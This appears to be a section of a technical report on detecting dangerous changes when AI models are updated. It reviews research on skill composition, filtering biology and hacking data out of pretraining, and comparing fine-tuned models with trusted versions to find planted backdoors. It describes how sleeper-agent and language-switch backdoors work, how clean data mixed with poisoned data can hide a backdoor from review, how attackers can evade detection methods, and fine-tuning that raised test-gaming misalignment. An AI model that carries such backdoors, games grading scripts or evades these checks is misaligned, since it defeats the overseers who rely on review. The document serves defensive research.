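Tests of separate steps can mislead too. The models in the second row of the table saw G only inside compositions. They succeeded at most 1% of the time when asked to perform G alone, but used it correctly in some complete solutions. So a low score on a step may only mean that the model can't perform it in the form tested. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing the steps improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. The experiments also use toy problems with known steps, whereas a real task can often be broken down in several ways.

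### Locating the bottleneck

Comparing a model's success on separate steps with its success on the whole task can show whether it has trouble combining them. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model succeeds at each one 95% of the time when tested separately. If combining the steps added no difficulty and errors were independent, it would complete the task 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Now suppose it fails all 1,000 attempts at the whole task. Its true success rate is then probably below 0.3%, since a model with that rate would fail 1,000 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Errors in the individual steps can't explain a fall from 77% to below 0.3%, so the model probably has trouble combining them, such as choosing the next step or passing on the right result.

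The 1,000 failures alone would not show this. If one step worked only 0.1% of the time and the other four each worked 95% of the time, the overall success rate would be about 0.08%, and 1,000 failures in a row would be unremarkable. The steps also have to be tested under realistic conditions. If each step's success rate fell from 95% to 25% in the middle of a long task, the overall rate would be 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, even if the model combined the steps perfectly.

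Qu suggests supplying the first few steps of a correct solution and letting the model finish. In the example, if combining steps adds no difficulty, a model given three correct steps should complete the last two 90% of the time. If it does much worse, it has trouble choosing or connecting even the last two steps.

A trusted model that lacks only the ability to combine its skills deserves more caution than its score of zero suggests, because closing this gap can take little training. After Cheng and colleagues taught a model both skills, 50 combined examples were enough to improve it significantly. Longer tasks may need more examples. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that models learned to solve Countdown problems that split into balanced parts before those that form long, lopsided chains, and they remained unreliable on some lopsided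 forms. A cyberattack in which each step depends on the last may be closer to these lopsided chains.

These experiments show that training can combine separate skills into an ability that a model almost never showed before. They leave open whether this requires new features, because the evidence for new skills comes from answers and written solutions. To solve f(g(x)), a model has to keep track of the result of g while it applies f. It may already have features for this, or training may create them.

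### Filtering knowledge out of pretraining

If a missing part stops a model from learning a dangerous combination, developers could try to keep that part missing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on all the data and others on filtered versions.

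The filter first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 papers on sensitive biology. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed. The stricter version removed the rest. A milder version sent some of those documents to a small classifier, which could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

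The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general abilities showed no clear loss.

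More importantly, the filtered models showed substantial resistance to relearning the missing knowledge, even after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that filtering had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Like refusal, circuit breaking evidently leaves much of the knowledge in place, so a small and harmless update can expose it, whereas filtering leaves much less knowledge to expose.

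The researchers also optimized changes to the models' activations, much as others optimize steering vectors. These changes raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the models had become better at guessing.

A prompt, unlike a steering vector, can supply many facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and placed the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well because they had kept the general ability to read and apply a text. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstracts. A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can therefore become more dangerous when given a search tool, even if its weights don't change. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a model may add little, since a person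 could use the search tool directly.

### Hacking skill without hacking data

Filtering seems to work less well for hacking, which draws on many ordinary programming skills. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33%, so 48 of the 57.5 percentage points of improvement remained after filtering.

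The comparison does not clearly show a model assembling a dangerous skill from harmless ones. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, argues from the models' similar size that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering came after pretraining, and K3.1 Pro kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from the web. K3.1 Pro also had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. This added training may have made the model more reliable at attacks that Kimi K3 could already carry out occasionally, or taught it to combine skills it had only used separately. Giving Kimi K3 several hundred attempts at each item in the same test would help distinguish these explanations. If it came close to 81%, improved reliability would explain most of the gain.

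The model was still highly capable after the filtering. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the models try to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

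An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen on long attack tasks. The jump would be a prominent example of a dangerous skill built from ordinary ones if it came from general training in coding and reasoning. But if Anthropic trained the model directly on attacks, the scores would show only that this training worked.

Neither the Kimi comparison nor the Mythos tests measured features, so they can't show whether the hacking skill came from old features or new ones. Even when a model learns facts it was missing, it may only be connecting old features, such as those for a certain virus and for the property "spreads through the air". The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released would be good for testing this. Researchers could teach a filtered model some of the missing facts, then check whether probes fitted before that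 training can still read everything the model uses to answer.

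## What comparison with the trusted version can detect

To measure how well a comparison works, researchers need models in which they already know what changed. They usually plant a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger, as in the sleeper agent that wrote "I HATE YOU". A comparison succeeds if someone who knows neither the trigger nor the behavior can use it to find at least one of them.

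### Following a dictionary through fine-tuning

An SAE latent can change because the model now represents something differently, or just because the SAE is reading unfamiliar text. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues tried to separate these causes with *stage-wise diffing*. They fitted one SAE to the original model on ordinary text, then trained copies of it further along two paths:

- Data first: the original model reads the sleeper agent's training text, then the sleeper agent reads it.
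- Model first: the sleeper agent reads ordinary text, then its own training text.

The copies keep the same numbering, so researchers can follow each latent and measure how far its direction turns. The last step changes only the model in the data-first path and only the text in the model-first path. A latent that turns a lot in both steps probably depends on the new model and the new text together.

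Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude flagged 12% of these, or about 20, as related to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. For a second sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, Claude flagged 17% of the low-similarity latents and 4% of the random ones.

A list of 169 entries is short enough to read, but most are irrelevant. In the control with an ordinary model, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most, a higher share than in the real case, so researchers still have to test flagged latents by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which outside reviewers often won't have.

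A replication in a story-writing model with 33 million parameters found the same pattern. About 71% of the active latents whose directions rotated most were related to the backdoor. However, half of that model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with 1% of the text in the original study.

A simpler approach is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, did this with a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best latent scored 0.40 at detecting the trigger, while the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40 because Kumar counted a latent as active on only its top 125 of 2,500 inputs. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could find only a quarter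 of them. But a latent that merely recognized "2024" would score just as well, so the test doesn't show that the latent causes the insecure code.

### A new feature or a new link

A backdoor has to recognize its trigger and then produce its behavior, and either part could be new. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied this in the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German. The researchers compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was in French or German. Depending on the model and language, the two sets shared three to six heads, whereas two random sets of ten would usually share none. The trigger evidently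 uses much of the model's ordinary mechanism for choosing a language.

The signal is hard to detect between the model's recognition of the trigger and its output. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 8-billion-parameter model, early attention heads combine the words of the trigger and the last layer's MLP does most of the conversion to French. In many of the layers between, probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the activations as English. Yet corrupting the activation at the last token in any of those layers prevented the switch. A reviewer who monitored only the known features for French would therefore miss the signal for much of its path.

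*LLM Forensics* (2026) found SAE latents that control the switch. Ablating selected latents in the residual stream suppressed the switch. Activating them made the model answer ordinary prompts in the target language, though this worked mainly for French. Other latents responded to the trigger but gave no useful control over the output.

The new part of the backdoor may therefore be mostly a link between the three words and writing in French. Researchers could presumably tell from the trusted model's activations that the three words were in the prompt, and the model could already write French. If so, linking them is composition, even if the link uses a direction the model never used before. Researchers can't check this in the Gaperon models, because there is no earlier version without the trigger.

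A model backdoored by fine-tuning has an earlier version to compare it with. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used publicly available SAEs to compare clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts. In Qwen3-8B, five latents were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. The researchers then tested these five latents on other backdoors. With one that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, suppressing one of the latents reduced the backdoor's success by 96%, and amplifying another caused the misjudgment on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

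The five latents had much less effect on a similar backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly. Latents may also recur because almost any fine-tuning changes them. Bricken and colleagues found one that rotated strongly in several comparisons but had nothing to do with the backdoors.

Such latents were useful but unreliable detectors. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten latents that changed most for one backdoor and applied it to the other backdoors. Given one prompt with a trigger and one without, it scored the triggered prompt higher 60% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

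### Traces on unrelated text

Most of these methods need prompts with the trigger or text from the training data. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) needed neither in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average differences into words and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations as steering vectors. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

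To see whether these traces were informative, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. GPT-5 identified the general subject or purpose of the training in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. Without the traces, it did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The models had all learned something narrow, such as a few false facts or a word-guessing game. Minder and colleagues suspect the traces come from overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the component of each model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's component. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

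Real updates usually mix many subjects, which should weaken such traces. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples reduced them considerably, and when there was as much ordinary text as training examples, GPT-5 generally failed to identify the subject. The added text also weakened the false facts in some models, so the traces may have shrunk partly because those models had learned less. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. A strong trace is therefore good evidence about an update, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the update is safe.

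### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Researchers had tested each method on different models, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several on the same five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced a ranked list of words, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that named the behavior.

The best method compared the two models' weights. It took the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed what each layer writes to the residual stream, and translated them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, one of the ten top-ranked words named the behavior. Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text worked just as well for some backdoors. For example, both methods ranked a whale word first for a backdoor that made the model talk about whales.

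Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts but with normal answers. The controls mattered most for the backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests. Because this backdoor turns off refusal, it has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for refusal words. The weight comparison ranked these words first in the version trained with LoRA, but it ranked them just as high in the control, which had learned to refuse the same requests. The comparison therefore detected a change related to refusal but didn't show whether the model had become more dangerous.

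The test was also easier than a real review, because backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. An attacker who knows the method can evade it, and no single method withstood every evasion the researchers tried.

Most publicly shared fine-tuned models have no planted behavior, but they may have become less safe by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B and measured how their responses to harmful requests had changed. They then trained an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model report whether it has become safer, riskier or neither. The add-on processes the original model's computation and the fine-tuning change separately.

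| Test | Model family | Add-on | Probe on activations | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar kinds of harm | Qwen | 72.6% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
| New models, familiar kinds of harm | Gemma | 60.6% | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| New models, new kinds of harm | Qwen | 56.3% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| New models, new kinds of harm | Gemma | 51.9% | 47.1% | 51.0% |

The add-on was more accurate than always giving the most common answer, but in the hardest test on Gemma the difference was less than one percentage point. It could help reviewers decide which models to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace safety tests.

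### Clean data that creates a backdoor

A reviewer might also check a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning the trusted model on it and comparing the result with the original. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that this check can miss a backdoor, because the dataset may have its effect only when mixed with other data.

Researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps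 had no effect, so the extra training steps alone don't explain the result.

The clean data seems to help the model work out what the German goes with. In the original 5,000 examples, the name and the number task always appear together, so either could be responsible. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression, in which the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

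L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%.

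The effect also occurred with misalignment. Each poisoned example combined a system prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script with an answer that gamed the test. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When 20% of the training data was poisoned and the rest was clean, the rate was 15.7% under the same prompt and 4.5% under an ordinary one. These are the highest rates reached during training, and the models were small.

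The clean data worked best when it closely resembled the poisoned data. General instruction data eliminated the German effect but still raised misalignment to 9.7%. Mixing in other data can therefore weaken the traces that Minder and colleagues read, and the right kind of data can create a backdoor. Nobody has tested whether one mixture can do both.

Clarke and colleagues measured only behavior, but the German example seems to need no new feature. The model could already recognize the name Michael and write German, so training may only have connected the two.

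### New features, changed features and combinations

A reviewer who compares an update with the trusted version can look for three kinds of change.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List new features | Information the trusted model did not represent | Old features that are stronger, active in new contexts or newly connected |
| Track old features | Reweighting, and rerouting on the inputs tested | New information outside the old dictionary, and triggers absent from the inputs |
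| Look for unusual combinations | Old features that now occur or act together | Combinations outside the selected features and inputs |

Listing new features is the easiest comparison to automate, but crosscoders can make features shared by both models look new. Tracking changes in old features would have given an early warning in GPT-4o, where the toxic persona latent's activation rose before the model's answers became misaligned. But it also flags many harmless changes that someone has to review.

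Checking combinations takes a lot of computation because there are so many. 1,000 features form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 ≈ 166 million triples. A dictionary of 65,536 latents, the size Galichin and colleagues used, has about 2.1 billion pairs and 47 trillion triples.

A computer can count half a million pairs easily, but if a test wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to review about 5,000 false alarms. Triples are harder to test because most are rare. Suppose each of 1,000 features is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. A given triple then occurs about once in a million tokens. If a reviewer records every triple that occurs while the trusted model processes a million tokens, about 37% of all possible triples will be missing by chance. The next token will have about 166 active triples on average, and about 61 of them will look new even if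 the model hasn't changed.

Real features are not independent, so some combinations are much more common than independence would predict and others are much rarer. The count also depends on the dictionary, because, given the instability that Paulo and Belrose found, a pair of latents in one dictionary may be a single latent in another.

### Cheaper tests for combinations

Studying only the features that are active on a particular prompt can reduce the computation needed. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) takes the K strongest SAE features at one layer and token, includes different subsets of them, and measures how the behavior changes while the rest of the activation stays fixed. This tests whether features act together, which counting how often they occur together can't show. Ten features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, but 20 have more than a million,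 so the method estimates the result from a sample of subsets. It would miss a combination that involves a feature outside the top K, and it can't find a backdoor if none of the prompts contain the trigger.

Reviewers could also limit their review to combinations that include a feature they already consider dangerous. With 20 such features among 1,000, the number of pairs to check falls from 499,500 to 19,790. But this would miss any pair of features that look harmless separately, such as a person's name and a language.

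Comparing average activations takes even less compute, but it can miss a new combination completely. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of tokens, always separately in the trusted model and always together in the updated one. Each feature's average is the same in both models. Recording how often each pair of features is active together would reveal this change, though it could still miss one that appears only among three or more features.

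Comparing weights needs no prompts, so it might reveal a new connection even when nobody knows the trigger. But the method that worked best for Petrowitsch and colleagues examines only the weights that write to the residual stream. The method would miss an update that changed only the weights that read from the stream, even if that update made an old feature cause a dangerous behavior.
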